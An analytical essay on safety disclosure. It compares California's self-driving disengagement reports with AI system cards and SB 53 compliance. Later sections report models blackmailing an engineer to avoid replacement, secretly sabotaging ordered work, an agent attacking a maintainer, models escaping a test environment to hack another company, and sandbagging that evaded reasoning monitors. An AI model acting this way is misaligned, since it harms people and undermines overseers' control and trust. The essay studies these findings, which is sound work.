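Tesla ranks first in the table based on a single drive around its headquarters. Baidu ranks ahead of Waymo, with four cars and six disengagements. At Waymo's rate, Baidu would have had about eight disengagements over the same distance, so the difference could easily be luck. Baidu's rate had also been almost 90 times higher the year before, at 4.86 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Its cars may have improved a great deal, but most of the drop seems more likely to have come from a change in routes, in the purpose of the driving or in what the company counted.

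Aurora's rate was about 140 times Waymo's. Its 2018 rate was even higher, at 11.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles, yet it raised $600 million in 2019 at a valuation of more than $2 billion, so its investors don't seem to have taken such figures at face value. The mileage is also easy to misread. Aurora's cars covered 39,729 miles in California that year, but people drove 26,300 of them manually. A reader who divided the 142 disengagements by the total mileage would get a rate of 3.6, about a third of the correct one.

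### Why the rates aren't comparable

A company's disengagement rate depends heavily on which roads it tests on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car disengages 0.05 times per 1,000 miles on freeways and 5 times per 1,000 miles on city streets. A company that drives 90% of its test miles on freeways and the rest in the city will report about 0.55 disengagements per 1,000 miles. With an identical car, a company that drives 90% of its test miles in the city will report about 4.5, roughly eight times as many.

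The mix of roads can also hide progress. Suppose the freeway company's engineers halve the disengagement rate on both kinds of road, and the company then feels confident enough to do half its testing in the city. Its reported rate will more than double, from 0.55 to 1.26, even though the car disengages half as often on each kind of road.

Aurora's disengagement rate barely changed from 2018 to 2019. But in a typical mile in 2019, its cars met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians as in 2018, according to its chief executive, Urmson (2020), in *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*. A flat rate on much busier streets could reflect considerable improvement, but the rate alone can't show it.

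The number of disengagements also depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to find faults will try new software on difficult streets, and may even cause failures deliberately to see how the car reacts, while a company preparing to carry passengers will repeat routes it knows. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), an article from the law firm Fenwick, found many disengagements that companies described only as "planned". That could mean a deliberately created malfunction, or software so immature that the company expected it to fail.

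Apple's reports show how the rule for counting disengagements can affect the published rate. Between April 2017 and June 2018, its cars drove 24,604 miles and it logged 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 software disengagements, or about three per mile in total, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). From July 2018, Apple reported only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. According to AppleInsider, it told the DMV that its earlier reporting had been "over-inclusive". Apple's published rate fell from 872 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018 to 8.5 in 2019. The new rule probably accounts for much of this drop, but Apple also cut its mileage by about 90%, so it may have been testing different things.

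Better cars probably explained some of the gap between Waymo and Aurora. Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads by then and was already giving some passengers in Phoenix rides with nobody behind the wheel. But readers couldn't tell from the two rates how much of the 140-fold difference came from the cars and how much from easier roads or stricter counting.

The written descriptions of each disengagement could have helped if the companies had used them well. Fenwick found that Pony.ai described each one specifically, while Toyota's research institute labeled almost all of its own "Safety Driver proactive disengagement". Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in self-driving cars, told Claims Journal (2020) that some of the industry's objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances themselves. That seems fair,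 since a company has little basis for complaining that its figures lack context if it could have supplied that context and didn't.

### Whether the duty changed testing

Critics have claimed that the reports influence where companies drive. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, said that comparing rates "creates perverse incentives" (Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*). To look good, he said, he would drive "easy freeway miles in California" and do his real testing elsewhere. Kyle Vogt, the chief technology officer of Cruise, accused companies of choosing demonstration routes without cyclists and pedestrians to limit disengagements (Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*). Fenwick's article asserted that the reports influenced both where and how companies tested. People have the same worry about hospital report cards,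 where a surgeon can improve the figures by avoiding the sickest patients.

All of this is weak evidence. Smith described what he would do in a hypothetical case. Vogt was talking about demonstration rides and didn't name a company in the passage quoted. He also had a commercial interest in the argument, because Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, where driving is hard. Fenwick's article gave no before-and-after comparison.

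The documented changes in testing are fewer and mostly have other explanations. Apple changed what it reported, which doesn't show that it changed how it tested. Aurora cut its autonomous driving in California from 32,858 miles in 2018 to 13,429 in 2019, as The Robot Report recorded, and shifted to simulation, which the DMV didn't count. Urmson's explanation, that road testing is slow and expensive compared with simulation, fits better than avoidance does, because Aurora drove its remaining miles on harder streets, which a company trying to improve its disengagement rate would have avoided.

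Cruise's results are more ambiguous. Its miles per disengagement rose from 7,635 in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second half, which the company attributed to technical upgrades and revised testing procedures. The upgrades may have made the cars better, and the new procedures may have made drivers less inclined to intervene, but nobody outside Cruise could separate the two effects using these totals.

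Claims Journal's article also stated that Arizona and Florida had become testing hubs partly because they had no disclosure requirements, but it offered no evidence for this motive. Companies together drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the final reporting year, up from about 2 million in 2018, though the total didn't rise every year. The disclosure duty therefore didn't drive the industry out of the state. It might still have pushed some of the more embarrassing tests elsewhere, and total mileage can't rule that out.

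The best evidence of distorted testing comes from a company's internal metric, which no law required. Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck developer, wrote on HackerNoon that it once displayed miles per disengagement on a status board, and that managers made clear investors cared about the figure. The figure improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer rode along and found that the truck still had problems. The safety driver had been taking over only when the truck endangered other traffic, believing that this helped the company.

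This story is more credible than an accusation against a rival because Starsky volunteered it against its own interest. It is only one case, and it shows the effect of investors paying attention to a number. A legal duty to publish the number would presumably increase that attention. Starsky also behaved differently from firms in the economic models, which skip a test when they fear bad news. It kept testing, but its tests became less informative and probably more dangerous for anyone near the truck.

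### How people read the rates

Much of the press used the disengagement rates to rank companies, since the reports were the only standardized public measure of the technology in the United States. Crowe reported the 2018 figures under the headline *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (Crowe, 2019). In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, Consumer Watchdog took the same kind of data as proof that the cars still needed human drivers, regardless of how the companies ranked.

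In February 2019, Waymo (2019) published a chart of its falling disengagement rate and advertised a 50% reduction. A year later, it tweeted that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology or distinguish it from competitors'. Its rate had improved again, so the criticism was not an excuse for poor results. Vogt called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, although Cruise had one of the best rates in the state. These objections carry more weight than Aurora's because Waymo and Cruise stood to gain from the ranking.

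The DMV said repeatedly that nobody should use the reports to compare companies. It doesn't seem to have relied on them much for enforcement either. Apart from revocations for failure to file, the State Assembly's paper describes DMV action against two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, both after crashes. A Pony.ai car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the company faced claims that it had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Both companies had low disengagement rates in 2019, so anyone who took the rates as a safety ranking would have trusted both, though figures from years earlier could hardly have predicted those crashes.

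### What replaced the reports in 2026

The last annual reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) repeats that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". By then they were poorly suited to the industry, because nearly half of the test miles, 4.192 million, were driverless, with no safety driver to take over, and commercial service was exempt. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. According to the State Assembly's paper, the DMV had known about cars stuck in traffic only from social media and the news.

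The rules that the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, abolish disengagement reports and replace them with several narrower measures, with 120 days for companies to prepare:

- In tests with a safety driver, companies must report each month every time the driver took over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably.
- For driverless cars, they must report immobilizations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it.
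- In all testing, they must report hard braking, defined as a loss of at least 3 meters per second of speed at a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
- They must also report miles driven and crashes.

The duties to report system failures, immobilizations, mileage and crashes now extend to commercial service.

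In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, and the department wanted data on actual failures rather than on "conservative safety practices". The department credits this argument largely to the industry, which collectively opposed expanding the old reports. The companies that had to publish the numbers therefore helped persuade the regulator to drop them, with a good argument but also an obvious interest in the outcome.

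Some of the new measures still leave companies discretion. A car's instruments can detect hard braking, but someone has to judge whether a driver took over because of a system failure. The definition of a system failure covers only malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". If a car misjudges one cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel, the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The old rule would have counted that takeover if safety required it.

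In addition to counts, California now requires a company that wants to test without a driver to describe its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its vehicles are safe. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the case must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to review it and has substantial discretion to refuse a permit.

### What carries over to language models

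A language model's score on a hacking test depends on the test setup, much as a car's disengagement rate depends on the streets where it drives. Language models are harder to compare, because car companies all measured disengagements per mile, while SB 53 prescribes no common unit. The DMV's warnings did little to stop people from ranking car companies, so a caveat in a system card will probably do little to stop them from ranking AI developers.

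Careful testing makes the figures look worse for both self-driving cars and AI models. A safety driver who intervenes early raises the disengagement rate, and a thorough evaluator may find that a model is more dangerous than it first appeared. Knowing that a number mattered to investors was enough to influence Starsky's driver, without any instruction to conceal anything. An AI developer's staff could similarly settle for the first reassuring result.

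A car company could keep a test out of its report by driving in Arizona, but under SB 53 an AI developer must summarize the assessments it carries out under its safety framework, wherever it runs them. The closest alternative for the developer is to leave a test out of the framework.

Car companies and AI developers also have different commercial incentives. Every car company wanted a low disengagement rate because it suggested that its car was safe and nearly ready to sell, while a low score on a hacking test may make a language model harder to sell. Nobody could repeat Aurora's year of driving, but outsiders can rerun some tests on a released language model, usually excluding those the developer ran before adding safeguards.

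Unlike California's AI regulators under SB 53, the DMV could also take away a company's permit and compare test figures with what happened on the road. Self-driving car companies reported 927 crashes to the federal government in the 12 months before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing, most of them minor. Crashes are frequent enough for regulators to check test figures against them. The catastrophes that SB 53 covers will hopefully be too rare for that, so a misleading test of a language model could go uncorrected for much longer.

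## The blackmail test in Anthropic's 2025 system card

Anthropic's system card of May 2025 reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, often attempted blackmail in a fictional test. This result drew the most attention to the card, and no law required Anthropic to publish it, whereas the DMV required California's car companies to publish their disengagement rates. That same spring, OpenAI released a model without a system card and Google released one weeks before its card was ready, and neither broke any law. Because all three companies' choices were voluntary, those choices can serve as a baseline for judging what SB 53 changed.

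### What the 84% measured

In the test, Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at an invented company and could read its emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the engineer responsible for this was having an affair. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values. The rate was higher when the replacement seemed to have different values, but Anthropic gave no figure for that case.

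Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred legitimate ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% is therefore an estimate of how often Claude Opus 4 would choose blackmail in this scenario, with this prompt and only those two options.

The 84% figure doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail a customer, which also depends on how often customers put it in a similar position. If one conversation in ten million did so and the 84% rate still applied, there would be about one blackmail attempt in every 12 million conversations. But nobody knew how common such situations were, or whether the rate would hold outside the test.

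In a follow-up study in June 2025, Anthropic asked the model to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. In 500 runs, it judged the situation to be real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed in 55.1% of those cases. It judged the situation to be a test 64.8% of the time and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. Even if it blackmailed in every run where it gave no verdict, the overall rate was at most 30%, compared with at least 86% without the question. Adding a few lines to the prompt thus lowered the rate by more than 50 percentage points. The rate in real deployments could be higher than the tests suggest, since the model blackmailed more often when it judged the situation to be real, although its stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its behavior.

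Anthropic wrote in the system card that extreme actions like blackmail were rare and hard to elicit, though more common than in earlier models, and that its concerns about the model's behavior didn't amount to a major new risk. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than earlier models because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, not because of the blackmail result.

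The card also reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had tested an early version of the model and advised against deploying it, even within Anthropic, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic attributed this mostly to the early version being too willing to follow harmful instructions, a problem it believed further training had largely fixed.

### From the card to the headlines

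News coverage began to omit the test's conditions within a day. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) kept the most important condition, that the blackmail occurred in a simulation, and Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived". But Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) presented the result as a general ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure in its headline without the scenario, next to Apollo's finding, and did not indicate that Apollo had tested an earlier version. Shibu (2025), in *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, mentioned the test scenario in the article, but the headline presented the result as a prediction about the reader.

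The June study of 16 models from several developers led to a different mistake. Anthropic's summary chart showed only five well-known models, all with blackmail rates of 79% or more, and Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%. But seven of the 16 models had lower rates, and one of them didn't blackmail at all with the standard prompt. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that Claude had "blackmailed users as part of an experiment", though the only victims were fictional.

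In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht explains why such results start arguments instead of settling them. If a model does *x* under conditions *y*, people who already worry about *x* take the result as confirmation, while everyone else points to *y*. He calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that people can see as either animal. He also suspects that finding the behavior in 1% of cases makes almost as good a headline as finding it in 50%.

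David Sacks, a technology adviser to the US president, said in 2026 in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline-grabbing result, that the model was following a form of instruction, and that nobody had seen such behavior in the wild. He was right that the researchers had shaped the result. Anthropic had already written that it kept revising the prompts to make harmful behavior more likely. But the prompts never told the models to blackmail anyone. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still did so in 37% of runs, compared with 96% without that instruction.

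Anthropic also said in June 2025 that it knew of no such case in real use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that comes close. After a volunteer maintaining a software library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

The scenario was vivid partly by design. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" that was visceral enough to make the risk feel real. That motive doesn't make the result false, but it weakens any complaint that the press sensationalized a dry technical finding.

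### A missing card and a late one

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public for free on March 25, 2025, without publishing any safety results. Fortune (2025) reported that Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". According to the timeline in PauseAI's campaign document *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a Google product head said the company hadn't published a model card because the release was "experimental". Google published a six-page card weeks later, in April. Fortune reported that a governance expert found it "meager" and "worrisome".

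OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card and didn't plan to publish one. A spokesperson said this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to a news report that AllSides (2025) reproduced.

Both companies were criticized, but no authority could fine them for a missing card, and neither is known to have lost customers over one. Google had promised governments that it would report on its safety testing. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing it of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models.

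In the theory of unraveling, buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news. In this case, mainly specialists, campaigners and politicians reacted this way. Other readers may never have noticed, since a missing document gives journalists much less to write about than a blackmail threat does.

### Whether the most open company looked the most dangerous

In May 2025, readers had a prominent blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 but no rates for other models to compare it with. The June study provided them, including for the two models whose cards were missing or late. In one version of the study's test, the model faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. In the other, which is closer to the test behind the 84% rate, the only threat was replacement by a system with the same goals.

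| Model | Blackmail rate, replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail rate, replacement only | System card at release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | No, weeks late |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | Yes |

The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly supports the claim that openness made Anthropic look worse. Google's model behaved almost as badly as Claude Opus 4, but it wasn't in the May headlines because nobody had published this test of it. GPT-4.1 is weaker support for the claim, because it blackmailed often when it had a conflicting goal but hardly ever when it faced only replacement. Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate of all 16 models in the replacement-only version, so its bad reputation wasn't simply the result of Anthropic being the only company to test for blackmail.

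The ranking may still be unfair to Claude, because Anthropic's researchers adjusted the prompts to get Claude models to misbehave and didn't search for scenarios in which other companies' models would misbehave and Claude wouldn't. A team that spent the same effort on GPT-4.1 might have found scenarios in which it misbehaved more.

It is harder to show that looking worse harmed Anthropic. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes a backlash on social media, where people said the results made them distrust the model and the company. Goldman predicted that other developers might become less open to avoid the same reaction. The omissions by Google and OpenAI can't be examples of this, because they came before Anthropic's card. OpenAI later published its *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) for a fairly small update, which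 is at least one sign against developers generally becoming less open. However, a developer can publish a card and still leave out embarrassing tests.

Anthropic also faced political attacks. In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused it of "fear-mongering" to capture regulators (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). But he was responding to a post by one of the company's founders, not to the blackmail test. His later comments on Fox Business are better evidence of political harm.

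Anthropic replies that safety is good for business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability". Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, thinks safety appeals to engineers, business customers and investors, who see the company's warnings as diligence, but that the same warnings alarm the general public. She points out that airlines stopped advertising their safety because it made people think about crashes. Her polls show growing distrust of AI as a whole, so they don't show how people reacted to Anthropic's disclosures.

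The commercial benefit is no better established than the penalty. The evidence for it is mostly claims by executives who would like it to be true, and Anthropic's growth has a simpler explanation. Its new models beat OpenAI's on a software engineering benchmark, and companies pay for good programming tools. Business customers presumably want a reliable model, but they may not reward a developer for publishing its model's worst behavior. At most, the record shows that a company could publish a very alarming result and still do well.

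### What SB 53 would have changed

SB 53 would probably forbid what Google did, because a large developer's report is now due at release. Calling the release "experimental" would be a weak defense, since the exemption for evaluation access hardly fits a model that anyone could use for free. A six-page card might still comply if it summarized the required assessments.

It is less clear whether SB 53 would require a report for GPT-4.1. The law defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, so OpenAI's opinion that GPT-4.1 wasn't one would no longer settle the question. A model below the cutoff would still need no report, and outsiders usually can't check whether a model falls below it because developers tend to keep the amount private.

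SB 53 would have made the less open companies publish something, but it probably would not have required Anthropic to publish the blackmail result, the most controversial disclosure of the spring. Anthropic's safety framework at the time required tests for dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous capabilities. The blackmail test belonged to a separate assessment of the model's behavior, which the company was trying for the first time. Threatening to expose an engineer's affair also falls far short of the mass casualties that count as catastrophic risk.

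Amodei wrote in a public statement that Anthropic supported the bill. This was consistent with the company's principles and also in its interest, because it already published its tests and had little to lose if its rivals had to do the same.

### What happened to the test

Anthropic kept using the test after the bad publicity. Lynch and colleagues write that later Claude system cards reported progress on it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly, meaning that it never resorted to blackmail. The company says the problems it found in the Claude 4 models prompted it to improve its safety training, much like the firm in the economic models that tests because it can repair what it finds. Anthropic could have made the same repairs without publishing the results, so they are better evidence for the value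 of testing than for the value of publishing.

A perfect score also became less informative once the test was famous. Anthropic found that training a model on situations very similar to the test reduced blackmail but didn't improve the model's behavior on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a near-zero blackmail rate after such training, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Readers who saw only the blackmail rate would have missed this.

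It is less clear whether other developers' system cards adopted a comparable test. The rates above for Google's and OpenAI's models come from Anthropic, not from those companies. Anthropic has since moved on to new scenarios, which it published on a research blog. In one, an AI agent objects to an experiment its employer ordered. Lynch and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, did so in 1 of 20, and ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs.

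The researchers warn against treating these results as a ranking, because they developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This time, a Google model looked the most dangerous partly because people working with a competitor had examined it closely, and Google couldn't have prevented that by publishing less.

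## OpenAI's risk ratings under California's disclosure law

The first prominent dispute over compliance with SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and gave it the company's first "high" rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards the rating required. In September, the Midas Project made new allegations about the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra models. OpenAI says it has complied with the law.

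Anthropic published its blackmail result voluntarily, whereas SB 53 required OpenAI to publish its safety framework and risk summaries in 2026. But OpenAI was already rating its models and publishing the ratings before the law took effect, so most of what follows would probably have been public anyway. The main change in 2026 was that breaking a published promise could be illegal.

### The "high" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex

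OpenAI based the rating on three sets of hacking tests. In one, the model had to work its way through simulated computer networks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for the previous version. A scenario counted as completed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Irregular, an independent evaluator, found that the model solved none of the challenges in another set of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model met its definition of "high", but couldn't rule it out. The rating was therefore a precaution, and a less cautious company could have given the same results a lower rating.

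The definition comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it already used before SB 53. A "high" cyber rating triggers several protections. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*, Nolan (2026) describes the disputed one as "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to catch a model that deceives or sabotages the company while its staff are using it.

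OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had recently realized the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and might seem to require these safeguards for "any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity". It said it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so on its reading the safeguards weren't required.

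This argument about risk is reasonable, because a model that can hack but loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to escape from the company's computers. The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model is weaker. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The same card also reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, which is some evidence against OpenAI's conclusion. Apollo Research found the model much better at sabotage than earlier models and warned that this could weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do. However, Apollo's tests were short, and Apollo instructed the model to commit sabotage, so the results don't show that it would try without being told to.

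OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the card that this monitoring wouldn't meet the standard for a full set of internal safeguards. If the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, OpenAI came close to admitting the breach.

Outside critics mostly sided with the Midas Project. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Calvin also complained that OpenAI hadn't updated its plan before the release. This second criticism seems more damaging, because SB 53 allowed OpenAI to rewrite the sentence openly and publish its reasons. OpenAI instead explained what it had meant by the sentence deep in a long document. The attorney general's office wouldn't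 say whether it was investigating.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said this clearly showed long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

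Johnston and other critics also thought the models had reached "critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, had rated GPT-5.6 only "high" because in testing the model couldn't carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended targets from start to finish. The hack was some evidence against that judgment, but not proof. Johnston told Nolan that the definition of "critical" was open to dispute, since it requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face qualified. The published rating also didn't cover the unreleased model, which may have done the hardest parts of the hack.

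### A second framework

In May 2026, between the two sets of allegations, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. OpenAI continued to use its Preparedness Framework alongside it.

This seems to have changed the legal status of the older document. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's commitments under the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in California, but in July she called the framework voluntary. Both descriptions may have been right when she wrote them, because SB 53's duty to follow a published framework now applies most clearly to the new one. A false statement about the older framework could still violate the law's ban on misleading the public, but such a violation is harder to prove than a broken commitment.

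The new framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by capability. For cyber offense, a Tier 1 model is roughly as helpful as public sources. A Tier 2 model lets a small group automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

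For loss of control, a Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations where someone has strongly prompted it to. A Tier 2 model has about the same impact as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of this scale "exploratory". OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand.

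### The missing tiers

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the three system cards mentions a tier. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, including by publishing no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through its system cards and frameworks.

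The cards contain ratings under the Preparedness Framework, in the same three categories that OpenAI used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, before SB 53 applied.

| Model | System card | Cyber | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement | Tier under the new framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Below high | High | Below high | Framework not yet published |
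| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | High | Below high | Framework not yet published |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | High | High | Below high | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | High | Below high | None |

The complaint about tiers is weaker than it first appears, because the new framework doesn't commit OpenAI to giving every model a tier in each of the four categories, although Nolan and Forlini write that it does. There are no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It says it will publish details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting", but doesn't promise to publish the tier itself.

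The complaint about loss of control is stronger because OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. SB 53 also covers the risk, so a summary of the estimate should be public unless OpenAI never made one, in which case it may not have followed its framework.

OpenAI's best defense is probably that the cards contain such evidence under other headings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports many tests of whether Astra could escape oversight. In one, OpenAI told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberately bad answers, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In another test, Astra had to break out of a restricted environment, and no attempt got past a monitor that could see both its reasoning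 and its actions.

These results are relevant to whether the model belongs in Tier 1 or Tier 2, since Tier 2 includes the ability to evade monitoring of a model's reasoning. The results are mixed, so choosing a tier requires weighing them against each other. Readers can find the results but not which tier OpenAI thought they implied, or whether it made that judgment at all. OpenAI updated the card on September 22 and 29, after the allegation, and its log of the changes doesn't mention a tier.

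### What "critical" means for Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

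OpenAI's rating describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so it is closer to a pre-mitigation result than to an assessment of the product as sold. OpenAI separately judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. These included training the model to refuse harmful requests, limiting access to its most advanced hacking abilities, and monitoring that can stop a task. A reader who sees only the rating might wonder why OpenAI would sell a product it considers critically dangerous.

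Having two frameworks adds to the confusion. The definition of "critical" cyber risk matches that of Tier 3 for cyber offense almost word for word, so a reader who compares the documents can work out that Astra belongs in Tier 3. The "high" biological rating similarly corresponds to Tier 2. But readers can't do the same for loss of control, because the nearest category in the Preparedness Framework, AI self-improvement, covers only one of the ways OpenAI thinks people could lose control of a model. A reader can't infer from a self-improvement rating below "high" how well Astra can hide what it is doing.

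The two labels also have different consequences. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework attaches no such promise to Tier 3. It says that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. But its clearest promise to stop development is in the Preparedness Framework, which probably isn't enforceable under SB 53.

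### What the law added to the reports

The clearest addition at OpenAI under SB 53 is the company's new framework of May 2026, though even that partly reflects European rules. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported in April 2025 that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The new framework includes manipulation again, more likely because of the EU's Code of Practice than SB 53, which doesn't cover it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), from February, also lists both manipulation and loss of control. The ratings in OpenAI's system cards follow the same scheme as in 2025.

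OpenAI's reports did change in other ways. By September 2026, the Astra card had a section on safeguards for internal use, including monitoring that alerts people who can stop the model's work. OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework required these safeguards because of Astra's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously, the two conditions it had insisted on in February. It attributed the stricter controls to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities, and nothing suggests that SB 53 prompted them.

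Google's reports offer a better comparison, since its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks late in 2025. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card in February 2026. The law may have caused the improvement, but so may the criticism Google received in 2025.

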